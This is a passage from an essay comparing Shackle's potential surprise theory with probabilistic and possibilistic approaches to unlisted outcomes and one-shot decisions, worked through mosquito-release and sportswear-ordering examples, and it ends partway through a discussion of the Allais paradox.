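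Derbyshire has since described the trial as supporting evidence for potential surprise theory, not a direct test of it. Even that may overstate the evidence, because probability theory would lead us to expect the same result. Whichever theory describes their uncertainty, people asked for a surprising house price should name a more extreme figure than people asked for a probable one. The practical finding is that people who plan for extremes will consider a wider range when asked what would surprise them. The trial measured only the width of the ranges, so it doesn't show whether the wider ones were better forecasts.

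## Outcomes nobody has listed

Asking people what would surprise them may lengthen their list of outcomes, but it can't guarantee that the list is complete. Shackle completed the list by adding a residual hypothesis. In his 1961 axioms, which Derbyshire reproduces, this covers every answer that doesn't fit under the listed hypotheses, "whether the individual has formulated it precisely or not at all". It therefore includes possibilities the person considered and left off, as well as those she never thought of.

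A thorough enough search can find some of the missing outcomes. Feduzi and Runde, in *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns*, give the attacks of 11 September 2001 as an example. Few people had imagined airliners being used as missiles, but the North American Aerospace Defense Command had considered the idea two years earlier and had run simulations of such attacks. No search could find certain other outcomes in advance, because only later events, including the decision itself, make them possible.

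An outcome that nobody has considered need not be rare. In another of Feduzi and Runde's examples, a gambler who has never heard of seven-sided dice leaves seven off her list, but a fair seven-sided die lands on seven once in every seven throws on average. It is therefore a mistake to give the residual a low probability, or a high degree of surprise, merely because nobody can think of anything that belongs in it.

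### The "other" category in risk analysis

Engineers who used probabilities ran into the same problem. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, define a risk as a list of triplets, each containing a scenario, its probability and the damage it would do. They then consider a criticism of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American assessment of nuclear accidents. The critic points out that the full list of scenarios is infinite and any analysis is finite, so he will always worry about scenarios the analysts haven't thought of.

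Kaplan and Garrick accept this point but reject the conclusion that nobody should build reactors, because an analysis of any alternative would be incomplete too. That is fair, but one option can still have more unlisted outcomes than another, or more serious ones. For example, releasing an insect that spreads by itself probably has more unlisted outcomes than leaving the wild population alone.

Their remedy is to add a category called "other" and estimate its probability from evidence, using Bayes' theorem. The theorem makes the new probability of a hypothesis proportional to its old probability multiplied by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The fact that no "other" scenario has happened yet is always available as evidence, because the analysts would have listed any that had.

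Suppose one analyst initially expects an unlisted type of accident once in 10 years of running a plant, and another expects it once in 100 years. Under a standard model of rare events, 90 years without such an accident would change their estimates to once in 100 years and once in 190 years. The accident-free record is therefore of some use, since it reduces their disagreement from tenfold to less than twofold.

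The count for "other" is always zero, because the analysts add each unforeseen accident to the list once it has happened. If the plants had had three such accidents in those 90 years, the count would still be zero, even though new kinds of accident had occurred once every 30 years on average. The analysts would learn more by counting how often they have had to extend the list.

### The yellow ball

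Derbyshire uses an example from Feduzi and Runde to show what happens when someone leaves out the catch-all. An observer wants to estimate the proportion of red balls in an urn that she believes contains only red and black ones. After drawing some of each, she draws a yellow one. She had given yellow a probability of zero, and multiplying that zero, as Bayes' theorem does, can never make it positive. The theorem also divides by the probability of what she has just seen, which is zero too, so the calculation has no answer. She has to make a new list of colours, choose new probabilities and start again, and she must do the same whenever another unlisted colour appears.

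The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed "Cromwell's rule", under which nobody should give a probability of zero to anything that is logically possible. The woman can't apply this rule to yellow if she has never thought of yellow. But she can give "some other colour" a probability above zero, and then the yellow ball no longer stops the calculation. The example therefore counts only against people who leave out this residual hypothesis, whether they are Bayesians or use degrees of surprise.

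Shackle knew that a probabilist could add a residual category for unlisted outcomes, but he called the idea that this solved the problem an "insidious fallacy", because she would still have to decide how much probability to reserve for it. Degrees of surprise don't have to add up to a fixed total, so he thought someone using them could add new outcomes without having reserved anything in advance.

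### How people judge catch-alls

There is good evidence that people reserve too little for outcomes that aren't listed. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein gave people a list of reasons why a car might not start, ending with "all other problems", and asked what share of failures each accounted for. People with the full list put 7.8 per cent under "all other problems". Another group's list left out the starter, the ignition and vandalism, so those causes now belonged under "all other problems". Going by the first group's estimates, the second group should have put 46.8 per cent there, but they put only 14 per cent. Professional mechanics underestimated the category about as badly.

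Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler found a similar effect in 1994. People estimated that natural causes accounted for 58 per cent of deaths in the United States. When others gave separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and "other natural causes", their estimates added up to 73 per cent. Tversky and Koehler argue that a more detailed description reminds people of cases they would otherwise overlook. Derbyshire gives the example of someone who thinks she is unlikely to be late tomorrow until she considers oversleeping, traffic and chance meetings one at a time.

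He argues that potential surprise avoids the bias, but these experiments don't support that conclusion, because participants estimated only frequencies and probabilities. A person who forgets what belongs under a vague heading may well rate it as too surprising, just as she would rate it as too improbable. At most, using surprise could make the mistake less harmful, because she wouldn't have to revise the other degrees when she discovered it.

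### A new hypothesis about the release

Suppose the mosquito agency's scientists now think of an outcome that wasn't on their list, X, in which the organism that causes the disease adapts so that the modified mosquitoes can carry it after all. They give X a probability of 0.20 and leave 0.05 for R, since they may have overlooked other things too. W, F and H, which previously had 0.95 between them, now share 0.75. If the scientists reduce all three in proportion, they multiply each by 0.75/0.95.

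If they use surprise instead, they might give X a degree of 0.1. They can leave the degrees for W, F, H and R unchanged, because W still has zero surprise and an exhaustive list needs only one zero. The table shows both methods and the degree of belief in each hypothesis, which is the degree of surprise given to its being false.

| Hypothesis | Probability before X | Probability after X | Surprise before X | Surprise after X | Belief before X | Belief after X |
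|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W: works | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| F: fades out | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| H: harms other species | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| X: disease adapts | not listed | 0.20 | not listed | 0.1 | not listed | 0 |
| R: something unlisted | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| W, F or H | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| None of W, F and H | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

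The fall in the probability of H illustrates Derbyshire's main worry. The scientists have learned nothing reassuring about other species, but the probability of harming them has dropped from 0.05 to 0.04. If this happened several times, policymakers might start to ignore a serious danger.

A subjectivist can reply that the listed outcomes had to lose probability because the scientists had underestimated what they were missing. If they had originally given R a probability of 0.25, they could have taken all of X's 0.20 from it and left W, F and H unchanged. The subjectivist can also reply that the reductions may be correct, because someone who has overlooked a one-in-five possibility has been overconfident about the others and should lower her probabilities for them.

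### Belief after a new rival appears

The surprise columns look more stable, but two consequences of Shackle's own postulates reduce this advantage. The first is that belief in W falls by half, although nobody has changed the surprise of W. Under his sixth postulate, the surprise of "not W", which is also the degree of belief in W, equals the surprise of W's least surprising rival. That rival was F, at 0.2, and is now X, at 0.1.

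Likewise, belief in any hypothesis that X would make false can't exceed 0.1, the surprise of X. Belief that one of W, F and H will happen falls from 0.4 to 0.1, much as its probability falls from 0.95 to 0.75. Belief that the release won't harm other species stays at 0.7, because X is compatible with it.

The last row of the table shows why. Before anyone thought of X, the residual hypothesis was "none of W, F and H", and the scientists gave it a degree of surprise of 0.4. It now has two parts, X and the new R, and by the rule for "or" its degree is the smaller of theirs, 0.1. So the scientists have revised an earlier judgement after all. They had at first found the unlisted outcomes too surprising, just as they had given them too little probability.

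In his earlier article, Derbyshire wrote that considering a new outcome need not affect a person's *disbelief* in the others. This is correct, but a new rival can still lower the degree of belief in a hypothesis without changing the hypothesis's own surprise, because it can lower the surprise of the opposite.

The second consequence is that if the residual R has zero surprise, nobody can believe any hypothesis that excludes R to any degree. R is a rival of every such hypothesis, so the hypothesis's least surprising rival also has zero surprise. The agency couldn't believe that the release would work, or that it would have any of the results on the list, however long that list became.

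This case is hard to avoid, because the chooser can hardly see obstacles to something nobody has described. The agency would still have some beliefs, but only about what will *not* happen. For example, it could believe to degree 0.7 that the release won't cause H, the harm on its list. But it couldn't believe that the release will do no harm of any kind unless it had a reason to find harmful unlisted outcomes surprising.

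The scientists can avoid this result by giving R a positive degree, but they need grounds for it. They might cite long contained trials in which nothing unexpected happened, or experience with similar insects. A probabilist could use the same evidence to defend a low probability for R, so using surprise instead of probability doesn't remove the need to judge how much might be missing.

It does allow a rougher judgement. In the original example, belief in W is 0.2 whether R has a degree of 0.2, 0.4 or 0.9, because no rival of W is less surprising than F. The scientists only have to decide whether an unlisted outcome would surprise them at least as much as the change fading out. With probabilities, changing R's number means changing at least one other.

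Another option is to leave out the residual. Katzner (1989), in *The "Comparative Statics" of the Shackle-Vickers Approach to Decision-Making in Ignorance*, starts with degrees of surprise for an incomplete collection of outcomes. The chooser then doesn't have to rate something she can't describe, but she can no longer work out how firmly she believes in a listed outcome. From W, F and H alone, the agency could infer only that its belief in W is at most 0.2, because an unlisted rival might be less surprising.

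Shackle's theory of choice also requires a gain or loss for each outcome, and a degree of surprise for R doesn't provide one. Once the scientists have described X, they can estimate how many infections would return and what that would cost, but they can't do this for R. Kaplan and Garrick likewise explain how to estimate the frequency of their "other" category but not the damage.

### Keeping the old ratios

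Economists who use probabilities have tried to show that a person can extend her list without starting again. Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed the best-known rule in 2013, under the name "reverse Bayesianism". In ordinary Bayesian learning, a person rules out some possibilities and scales up the probabilities of those that remain, keeping their ratios. Karni and Vierø reverse this. When a person discovers new possibilities, she scales down the old probabilities and keeps their ratios. If P is her old probability and P⁺ her new one, then for any two old possibilities A and B,

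P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B)

When the scientists added X, they followed this rule for the described outcomes and kept the probabilities of W, F and H in the ratio 12:6:1. If they later rule out both X and R, their probabilities for W, F and H will be the same as if they had never thought of X.

The rule answers part of Derbyshire's complaint. H has lost probability, but it is still one twelfth as probable as W, so the scientists don't regard it as any less important relative to the other listed outcomes. The rule doesn't determine how much probability X should get, so the scientists have to use their judgement to choose the 0.20, as well as the 0.05 that they keep for R.

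In 2017 Karni and Vierø extended their theory to people who expect to discover things they can't yet imagine. They showed that if a person's choices meet certain conditions, those choices reveal both the probability she gives to such a discovery and the utility she gives to the unknown consequence. This utility formally fills the gap in the payoffs, but it reflects how much she fears or welcomes the unknown and gives her no information about what the consequence will be.

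Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argued in 2021 that the old ratios should sometimes change. In one of their examples, a man sees his partner entering his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would work late. He becomes convinced that they are having an affair, and thinks it much less likely that they are just good friends. Then someone suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for him, which he hadn't considered. The suggestion explains what he saw, so he should now find an affair less probable relative to a friendship. Under reverse Bayesianism, he would have to keep the old ratio.

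The release example has the same problem. The disease can only adapt to the modified mosquitoes if the change spreads and persists, so X mostly describes releases that the scientists would previously have counted as successes. They should probably take the 0.20 from W alone. This leaves W at 0.40, F at 0.30 and H at 0.05, and the probability of harming other species doesn't fall. A person who uses probabilities can prevent the fall that worries Derbyshire by asking how the new outcome is related to the old ones.

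Someone who uses degrees of surprise must ask the same question. Derbyshire accepts that a degree of surprise should change when a discovery undermines the reasoning behind it. His claim covers only discoveries that leave the reasoning intact, and the surprise party example shows that many don't.

Steele and Stefánsson also point out that people learn to recognise situations in which they are likely to have overlooked something. An experienced ecologist may expect more unforeseen results from releasing a new organism than from draining a familiar pond, even though she can't name them in either case. This gives her a reason to reserve more probability for the residual, though it doesn't determine how much.

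### Probability for kinds not yet seen

In some fields, the probability of an unlisted outcome can be estimated from data. Biologists who collect insects want to know how likely the next specimen is to belong to a species they haven't caught before. In 1953, I. J. Good published an estimate that developed an idea of Alan Turing's. He divided the number of species caught exactly once by the total number of specimens. If 10 of 200 insects belong to species caught only once, the probability that the next insect belongs to a new species is about 10/200, or 0.05. This estimate uses how often new kinds have been turning up, which Kaplan and Garrick's calculation did not include.

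Other statistical models reserve probability for new kinds from the start. In one of the simplest, after *n* observations, the next is of a new kind with probability θ/(θ + *n*), and of a kind already seen *k* times with probability *k*/(θ + *n*). A larger θ makes new kinds more probable. Suppose θ is 1 and a woman has drawn six red balls and four black ones. She gives red a probability of 6/11, black 4/11 and a new colour 1/11. Then she draws a yellow ball. Her probabilities are now 6/12 for red, 4/12 for black, 1/12 for yellow and 1/12 for another new colour.

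She doesn't have to start again, and she never had to think of yellow beforehand. The ratio of red to black is still 3 to 2, as reverse Bayesianism requires. These models are a largely successful reply to the argument from the yellow ball in cases with a long series of observations, such as urns and insects.

Crucial decisions are harder to fit into these models, which treat observations as draws from the same source, in an order that doesn't matter. The agency will make only one release, but it could look at earlier introductions of new organisms, such as insects that farmers imported to control pests. If there were 60 of these and 6 had a kind of result that occurred only once, Good's method would give a probability of 0.1 that the next result would be of a new kind. But someone would have to decide which introductions were similar enough to count and what makes two results the same kind.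 Dividing the results more finely would make more of them unique, which would raise the estimate. The estimate also doesn't show whether a new kind of result would be harmless or catastrophic.

### Decision trees that grow new branches

The economist Hammond (2026) addresses missing payoffs as well as missing outcomes in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*. A decision tree is a diagram whose branches represent choices and chance events. Hammond names Shackle as one of his inspirations and accepts that nobody can draw a complete tree in advance, but he keeps expected utility as the rule for choosing.

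He illustrates this with the story of Odysseus and the Sirens. Sailors who don't know about the Sirens think they can either pass close to the island and arrive early, or avoid it and arrive late. They choose to pass close, which is the best option they know of, and die there. The sorceress Circe warns Odysseus that sailors who hear the singing never leave. She then suggests that the crew block their ears with wax, and finally that he have himself tied to the mast so that he can listen and survive. Her advice adds possibilities to his decision tree, whereas ordinary learning would only change the probabilities of those already in it.

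In Hammond's procedure for people without a Circe, the chooser cuts off the branches that are too complicated to analyse. At each cut she puts a single number, her estimate of the expected utility she would have calculated by analysing the whole branch. She then chooses the option with the highest expected utility. Before her next decision, she removes the branches she can no longer reach, adds any she has discovered, and calculates again.

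To add a branch like X, she inserts a new event into an existing branch, so that things either continue as before or go in the new direction. The old utilities don't have to change, because she fixes the scale with two reference outcomes, which in the release example could be W at 1 and H at 0. The agency can then find a utility for X by comparing it with lotteries between W and H, while F keeps its 0.5.

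Hammond endorses reverse Bayesianism for trees that grow in this way, provided every chance event in them has a positive probability. He replies to Steele and Stefánsson that their counterexamples show the limits of considering only belief changes that come from adding and cutting branches. His reply narrows the rule's scope but does not show that the counterexamples are wrong.

The procedure also gives a reason for caution about irreversible decisions. Hammond cites a 1974 article by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who argued that the expected benefits of such a decision should reflect the options it removes. The mosquito agency has to decide once and for all, but an agency that could wait might discover X in the meantime and still be able to choose whether to release the insects. It could therefore assign a higher value to waiting, even if it had no idea what it would discover.

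The agency would treat R as a branch that it cuts off immediately, and would assign a utility at the cut. This number replaces the arbitrary utility of 0 in the original example. If R has a probability of 0.05, the number would have to be below −6 to make holding off the better option, but it is hard to know what number to choose. Hammond points to chess programs, which can estimate the value of a position by playing many random games from it. This works because the rules of chess determine every possible move, but nobody has rules for simulating an outcome that hasn't been described. Hammond acknowledges that full rationality would require some justification for these numbers. He suggests that simulation and scenario planning could improve them, but both start from possibilities that someone has already thought of.

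## Choosing by the most striking gain and the most striking loss

In Shackle's theory of choice, the chooser looks at one gain and one loss from each option, the two that most hold her attention, and compares the options by these pairs rather than by averages. Earl and Littleboy (2014), in *Potential Surprise and Choice*, date the beginnings of the theory to the summer of 1937. After a run of articles, Shackle published it in *Expectation in Economics* early in 1949, and he was replying to reviewers by the end of that year. In the book he rejected both probabilities and the idea that people add up scores for outcomes that exclude one another. Most of the later argument was about the second point.

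### From outcomes to a choice

The chooser first values each outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a neutral outcome, which would leave her no better or worse off. She also gives each outcome a degree of surprise. In a typical investment, modest gains and losses have zero surprise, and larger ones have more, up to the maximum.

Shackle then introduces an ascendancy function, A(*x*, *y*), which measures how strongly a gain or loss of size *x* with surprise *y* holds the decision-maker's attention. Ascendancy rises with the size of the gain or loss and falls with its surprise. The gain with the highest ascendancy is the focus gain, and the loss with the highest ascendancy is the focus loss.

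Derbyshire describes an entrepreneur considering a $5,000 investment. On a scale of surprise from 0 to 10, her focus gain is $25,000 at about 4 and her focus loss is $10,000 at about 3. (She can lose more than her stake, presumably because the business could run up debts.) He doesn't specify an ascendancy function, so suppose ascendancy is the amount multiplied by (1 − surprise/10). The other four rows of the table are also invented, to show why these two outcomes stand out.

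| Outcome | Surprise | Ascendancy |
|---|---|---|
| Gain of $12,000 | 0 | 12,000 |
| Gain of $25,000 (focus gain) | 4 | 15,000 |
| Gain of $40,000 | 7 | 12,000 |
| Loss of $4,000 | 0 | 4,000 |
| Loss of $10,000 (focus loss) | 3 | 7,000 |
| Loss of $15,000 | 6 | 6,000 |

Focus gains from different investments are hard to compare because they can differ in both size and surprise. Shackle therefore standardises each focus outcome by replacing it with the amount that would hold the chooser's attention equally strongly if it had zero surprise. With this ascendancy function, the entrepreneur's standardised gain is $15,000 and her standardised loss is $7,000.

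Each option is now a single point on a map, with the standardised loss on one axis and the standardised gain on the other. Indifference curves join points that the chooser finds equally attractive. They slope upwards because she will accept a larger loss only for a larger gain. She chooses the option on the curve she most prefers.

Suppose the entrepreneur can also make a safer investment, with a focus gain of $10,000 at surprise 2 and a focus loss of $5,000 at surprise 4. The standardised values are $8,000 and $3,000. If she requires $2 of gain for each $1 of loss, the standardised gain exceeds what she requires by $1,000 for the original investment and $2,000 for the safer one, so she takes the safer one. If she requires only $1 of gain, the margins are $8,000 and $5,000, and she takes the original. The map represents her attitude to loss, and the ascendancy function represents her attitude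 to surprise. In Katzner's version of the theory, as Kwak presents it, a separate "decision index" ranks the focus pairs directly, without standardisation.

Under Shackle's definition, the focus outcomes need not be the extremes. The entrepreneur in the table thinks a gain of $40,000 or a loss of $15,000 is possible, but finds each too surprising to hold her attention. Derbyshire instead describes the focus outcomes as amounts that the entrepreneur believes the investment cannot exceed, and says that the method concentrates on best and worst cases. This discrepancy weakens Derbyshire's suggestion that the theory would have favoured an early Covid-19 quarantine in Britain. If ministers had found a catastrophe surprising enough, a milder and less surprising loss could have become the focus.

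Derbyshire acknowledges that the quarantine's effects are also hard to compare, because some were admissions to intensive care and others were lost output. Shackle never directly explained how to compare outcomes measured in different units. Derbyshire suggests ranking the criteria by importance and checking the options against each in turn, until the chooser finds an option whose focus outcomes are acceptable on every criterion.

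### The release example

The mosquito agency can treat holding off, which has a utility of 0.45, as the neutral outcome. The table uses the original four outcomes and the same kind of ascendancy function, with surprise now measured from 0 to 1.

| Outcome | Gain or loss | Surprise | Ascendancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| W: works | +0.55 | 0 | 0.55 |
| F: fades out | +0.05 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| H: harms other species | −0.45 | 0.7 | 0.135 |
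| R: something unlisted | −0.45 | 0.4 | 0.27 |

The focus gain is W and the focus loss is R. The standardised gain (0.55) is about twice the standardised loss (0.27), so the agency should release the mosquitoes unless it counts a standardised loss as more than about twice as important as an equal gain.

Since R's utility of 0 is only a convention, a different convention could change the decision. The agency could instead leave R out, on the ground that gains and losses hold attention by being imagined and it can't imagine an outcome it has not described. The focus loss is then H, and the agency would hold off only if it gave losses at least about four times the importance of gains. Shackle criticised probability for its treatment of unlisted outcomes, but on this reading his own rule leaves them out of the choice.

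The choice also depends on the distances between degrees of surprise, which play no role in the postulates. With the same formula, replacing the degrees 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 with 0.01, 0.02 and 0.9 raises the ascendancy of R from 0.27 to 0.44 without changing their order. An agency that weights losses one and a half times as heavily as gains would then hold off instead of releasing. A ranking of outcomes by surprise is enough only if the agency can also compare gains and losses directly, for example by saying whether R holds its attention more than an unsurprising loss of 0.3 would.

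### Ignoring all the other outcomes

The most obvious objection to Shackle's rule is that it considers only two outcomes, which is too few. Suppose the agency finds a free way to collect genetic samples during the release. It would then learn much more if the change fades out, which raises the utility of F from 0.5 to 0.9. Suppose it also finds a free way to protect the species most at risk, which raises the utility of H from 0 to 0.4. The improved release is better if F or H happens and no worse if W or R happens. But F's ascendancy is now only 0.36, still below W's 0.55, so W is still the focus gain, and R is still the focus loss. By Shackle's rule, the agency should therefore be indifferent between the two releases.

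With the probabilities from the original example, the improvements raise the expected utility of releasing from 0.75 to 0.89. The improved release has a higher expected utility than the unimproved one whenever F or H has a positive probability.

Shackle could add a tie-breaker: when two options have the same focus pair, the agency prefers one that is better somewhere and worse nowhere. This would settle exact ties but not near ones. If the improvements reduced the utility of W from 1 to, say, 0.99, the focus gain would be slightly smaller and the agency would reject them, despite their large benefits under F and H.

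Shackle defended looking at so few outcomes mainly by arguing that only one outcome can happen. If gains of £1,000 and £100 are both entirely unsurprising, the thought of £100 adds nothing to the attraction of £1,000, because the chooser will never receive both. This is a reasonable account of daydreaming about a prize, but it doesn't explain why the smaller gain is irrelevant to the choice, since it still matters what the chooser will receive if the £1,000 does not come. Someone who calculates an expected utility also accepts that only one outcome will happen, but she considers how well she would do in each case.

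A better defence of Shackle's rule comes from a paper on choice under complete ignorance, which one of his critics, the American economist Kenneth Arrow, wrote with Leonid Hurwicz for a 1972 volume in Shackle's honour. They required, among other things, that a decision should not change when someone splits a possibility into several with identical consequences, or merges them again. They proved that a chooser who meets their conditions can rank options only by their best and worst outcomes. If every outcome has zero surprise, Shackle's focus outcomes are the best and the worst, so his rule fits the theorem. Ignoring the outcomes in between then follows from requiring that the decision not depend on how the possibilities are divided. However, the theorem applies only to complete ignorance, so it does not cover the mosquito scientists, who regard some outcomes as more surprising than others.

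Arrow had made a different objection in 1951, that under Shackle's rules a person gains nothing by spreading her money over independent risks. Suppose each of two ventures could double her money with no surprise, or lose all of it with surprise 0.5. If she puts half her money into each, she loses everything only if both fail. Under Shackle's rule for "and", the surprise of both failing is the larger of the two individual surprises, which is still 0.5. Her focus gain and focus loss are therefore the same as if she had put all her money into one venture. If each venture instead had a 0.2 probability of failing, splitting the money would reduce the probability of losing everything from 0.2 to 0.04.

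Shackle accepted probabilities for insurers, but this doesn't help a firm with two or three large, unrelated projects, which are too few for a table of frequencies. The firm still has good reason not to stake everything on one of them.

### Attention as a reason for choosing

The rule is more convincing as a description of behaviour. Many people buy both lottery tickets and insurance, which is hard to explain if they have one fixed attitude to risk. In Shackle's theory, the same person can find both attractive, because a lottery ticket offers a very large focus gain for a trivial focus loss, and an insurance policy removes a large focus loss for a small premium.

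Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer start from the same puzzle in *Salience theory of choice under risk* (2012). In their theory too, striking payoffs attract attention and get extra weight. But every outcome keeps some weight, and the chooser still adds up the weighted payoffs. The extra weight also distorts her choice, moving it away from the one she would make with the true probabilities.

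Shackle did not think there were true probabilities in a crucial decision, so he could not describe attention as a distortion of them. He still needed to explain why a person should decide by the outcomes that hold her attention. A vivid documentary about an ecological disaster might make H more arresting to the agency without giving it any new information about the size of the harm or the obstacles to it. The film could change the decision if the ascendancy function describes the agency's actual attention. If the function instead describes how much attention an outcome deserves, the film should make no difference, but the theory then needs a standard of deserved attention, which psychology alone does not provide.

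### How the debate of the 1950s ended

The theory failed even though it had an audience. Zappia, in *Non-Bayesian decision theory ante-litteram*, calls it the only formalised attempt of its time to describe behaviour under uncertainty without probability, an aim that Knight and Keynes had shared. Some of its critics were sympathetic, including the economist Charles Carter, who published a revised version in 1953 and edited a book on business decisions with Shackle the following year.

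Decision theorists lost interest in Shackle's theory in the early 1960s. *Non-Bayesian decision theory ahead of its time* (Zappia, 2014) uses Shackle's correspondence to attribute this partly to his failure to understand the subjectivists and partly to his decision not to work with the critics who liked his theory.

According to Zappia and Basili, some of Shackle's critics saw that the ascendancy function could serve to distort the weights a person gives to outcomes. On this interpretation, the person weighs every outcome, but the weights need not sum to 1, and attending to only two outcomes is an extreme case. Shackle failed to develop these suggestions, which came from Arrow, the psychologist Ward Edwards and the economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen. Later theories of choice do use non-additive weights, and Zappia and Basili think Shackle's theory would have been a more satisfactory rival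 to Savage's if he had moved in this direction. It would also have been a different theory, because the chooser would again have been adding up scores for exclusive outcomes.

According to Kwak, Georgescu-Roegen also complained about the theory's loose formal structure, which Kwak thinks helped keep the theory out of modern decision theory. Katzner and other economists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst gave the theory a stricter mathematical form in the last quarter of the century. Earl (2024), in *G. L. S. Shackle’s introspective behavioral economics*, finds that the theory contains elements of two ideas that later became far better known. One is Herbert Simon's "satisficing", in which people look for an option that is good enough. The other is prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people treat gains and losses.

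### Guo's one-shot decision theory

Peijun Guo proposed a similar method, one-shot decision theory, in 2011. Each possible state of the world has a degree of possibility, π, from 0 to 1, with at least one state at 1. For the release example, we can take this as 1 minus the surprise. Each combination of an option and a state also has a degree of satisfaction, *u*, from 0 to 1. The chooser selects one state for each option, called its focus point, and then takes the option with the highest satisfaction at its focus point. Guo's chooser normally looks at one state per option, while Shackle's looks at a gain and a loss together.

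Guo defined twelve types of focus point for people with different attitudes to possibility and satisfaction. *Newsvendor Models for Innovative Products with One-Shot Decision Theory* (Guo and Ma, 2014) uses four of them. The formulas for the active and passive types also appear in the optimistic and pessimistic rules of possibility theory. The table applies all four types to the release, with possibilities of 1 for W, 0.8 for F, 0.3 for H and 0.6 for R.

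| Type | State the chooser looks for | Formula for the focus point | Focus if released | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Possible and good | Highest min(π, *u*) | W | Release |
| Passive | Possible and bad | Lowest max(1 − π, *u*) | R | Hold off |
| Apprehensive | Unlikely and bad | Lowest max(π, *u*) | H | Hold off |
| Daring | Unlikely and good | Lowest max(π, 1 − *u*) | F | Release |

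Holding off gives a satisfaction of 0.45 in every state. The daring agency wants a good outcome that is not very possible. Oddly, this rules out W for being too possible, so the agency focuses on F. It releases the mosquitoes because doing so gives 0.5 in F, slightly better than 0.45.

Guo and Ma's main example is a shop in Yokohama that must order a new style of sportswear before the season starts, with no sales records and no chance to reorder. Each item costs ¥7,000 and sells for ¥10,000. An unsold item is worth ¥1,000, and each customer the shop turns away costs it ¥4,000. If the shop orders *q* items and customers want *x*, its profit in thousands of yen is 9*x* − 6*q* when demand is below the order and 7*q* − 4*x* otherwise.

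An expert expects demand to be between 300 and 800 items and compares five ranges of demand in pairs, saying how much more possible one is than the other. Guo and Ma convert these comparisons into degrees of possibility and fit a triangle to them. The triangle rises from 0 at 294 items to 1 at 550 and falls back to 0 at 920. They scale satisfaction from 0 for the largest loss the shop could make to 1 for the largest profit.

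The active shop's best order turns out to be its own focus point, so it expects to sell exactly what it orders. It finds this order by setting satisfaction equal to possibility:

(3*q* + 2,874) / 5,634 = (920 − *q*) / 370

which gives *q* ≈ 611. The passive shop worries about one low demand and one high demand, and orders the amount that makes them equally bad. The apprehensive shop does the same with the two ends of the range. Guo and Ma print orders of 619 for the active shop and 529 for the passive one, but the exact solutions of their equations are 611 and 512.

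| Type of shop | Demand it focuses on | Order | Profit if demand is 550 (thousand yen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 611 | 611 | 1,284 |
| Passive | 397 and 772 | 512 | 1,384 |
| Apprehensive | 294 and 920 | 487 | 1,209 |
| Daring | 920 | 920 | −570 |

For comparison, a shop that treated the same triangle as a probability distribution and maximised its average profit would order 593.

The daring shop bases its order on a demand with a possibility of 0. Guo and Ma allow this because they take a possibility of 0 to mean that a state would be abnormal, not that it could never occur. But the expert had put the highest demand at 800, and 920 comes only from extending a straight line. The apprehensive shop's order also depends on that line, and would be 454 instead of 487 with the expert's original limits of 300 and 800.

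Some of the theory's predictions would also be strange advice. The wholesale price has no effect on the apprehensive shop's order, and a higher selling price reduces it. If the shop could sell each item for ¥12,000, it would order only 461. The higher price raises its satisfaction more when demand is high than when it is low, and a smaller order restores the balance. Guo and Ma point out that models of loss-averse retailers have produced similar results, and regard their theory as an explanation of such behaviour.

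A more serious problem is that improving an option can make the chooser reject it. Suppose an active chooser considers a venture in which sales may be brisk, with a possibility of 0.5 and a satisfaction of 0.9, or normal, with a possibility of 1 and a satisfaction of 0.4. She focuses on brisk sales, because min(0.5, 0.9) is larger than min(1, 0.4), and values the venture at 0.9. Then a supplier's price cut raises her satisfaction from normal sales to 0.6. Her focus moves to normal sales, and she now values the venture at only 0.6. If another option guaranteed her a satisfaction of 0.7, she would choose the venture before the price cut and reject it afterwards.

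Under Shackle's original rule, improving an option never makes it rank lower, because an improvement can only raise the standardised gain, lower the standardised loss or leave them unchanged. Katzner's version can produce the same reversal as Guo's if the decision index penalises surprise more heavily than the chooser's attention does.

*Approaches to multistage one-shot decision making* (Guo and Li, 2014) applies the theory to a series of decisions, each made only once. The chooser works backwards from the last stage and ties the payoff at each stage to the focus points of the next. Guo and Li call the method "scenario-based", in contrast to theories that treat every option as a lottery.

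### Focus theory and the paradoxes of choice

Guo's *Focus theory of choice* (2019) revised the theory and gave it axioms. In the revised version, people in an optimistic frame of mind focus on a relatively high payoff with a relatively high probability, and people in a pessimistic one focus on a relatively low payoff with a relatively high probability. The theory is meant to cover known probabilities, unknown probabilities and complete ignorance, so it no longer excludes probability from one-time decisions.

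Zhu, Li and Guo (2022) set out the optimistic version in *A bilevel optimization model for the newsvendor problem*. They divide each probability, or probability density, by the highest one to get a relative likelihood, π. The focus of an order is the demand that maximises min(φπ, *u*), and the retailer chooses the order whose focus has the highest min(κπ, *u*). The number φ represents optimism, because a high value lets the retailer focus on a good outcome even if it is unlikely. The number κ represents confidence in the decision and works the same way when she compares orders.

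Guo claims that the theory resolves a paradox that the French economist Maurice Allais presented in 1953. In a common version, people first choose between $1 million for certain and a ticket with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11 per cent chance of $1 million and a 10 per cent chance of $5 million. Many take the certain million and then the chance of $5 million. No utilities can justify both choices under expected utility, because the second pair is just the first with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million removed from both options.

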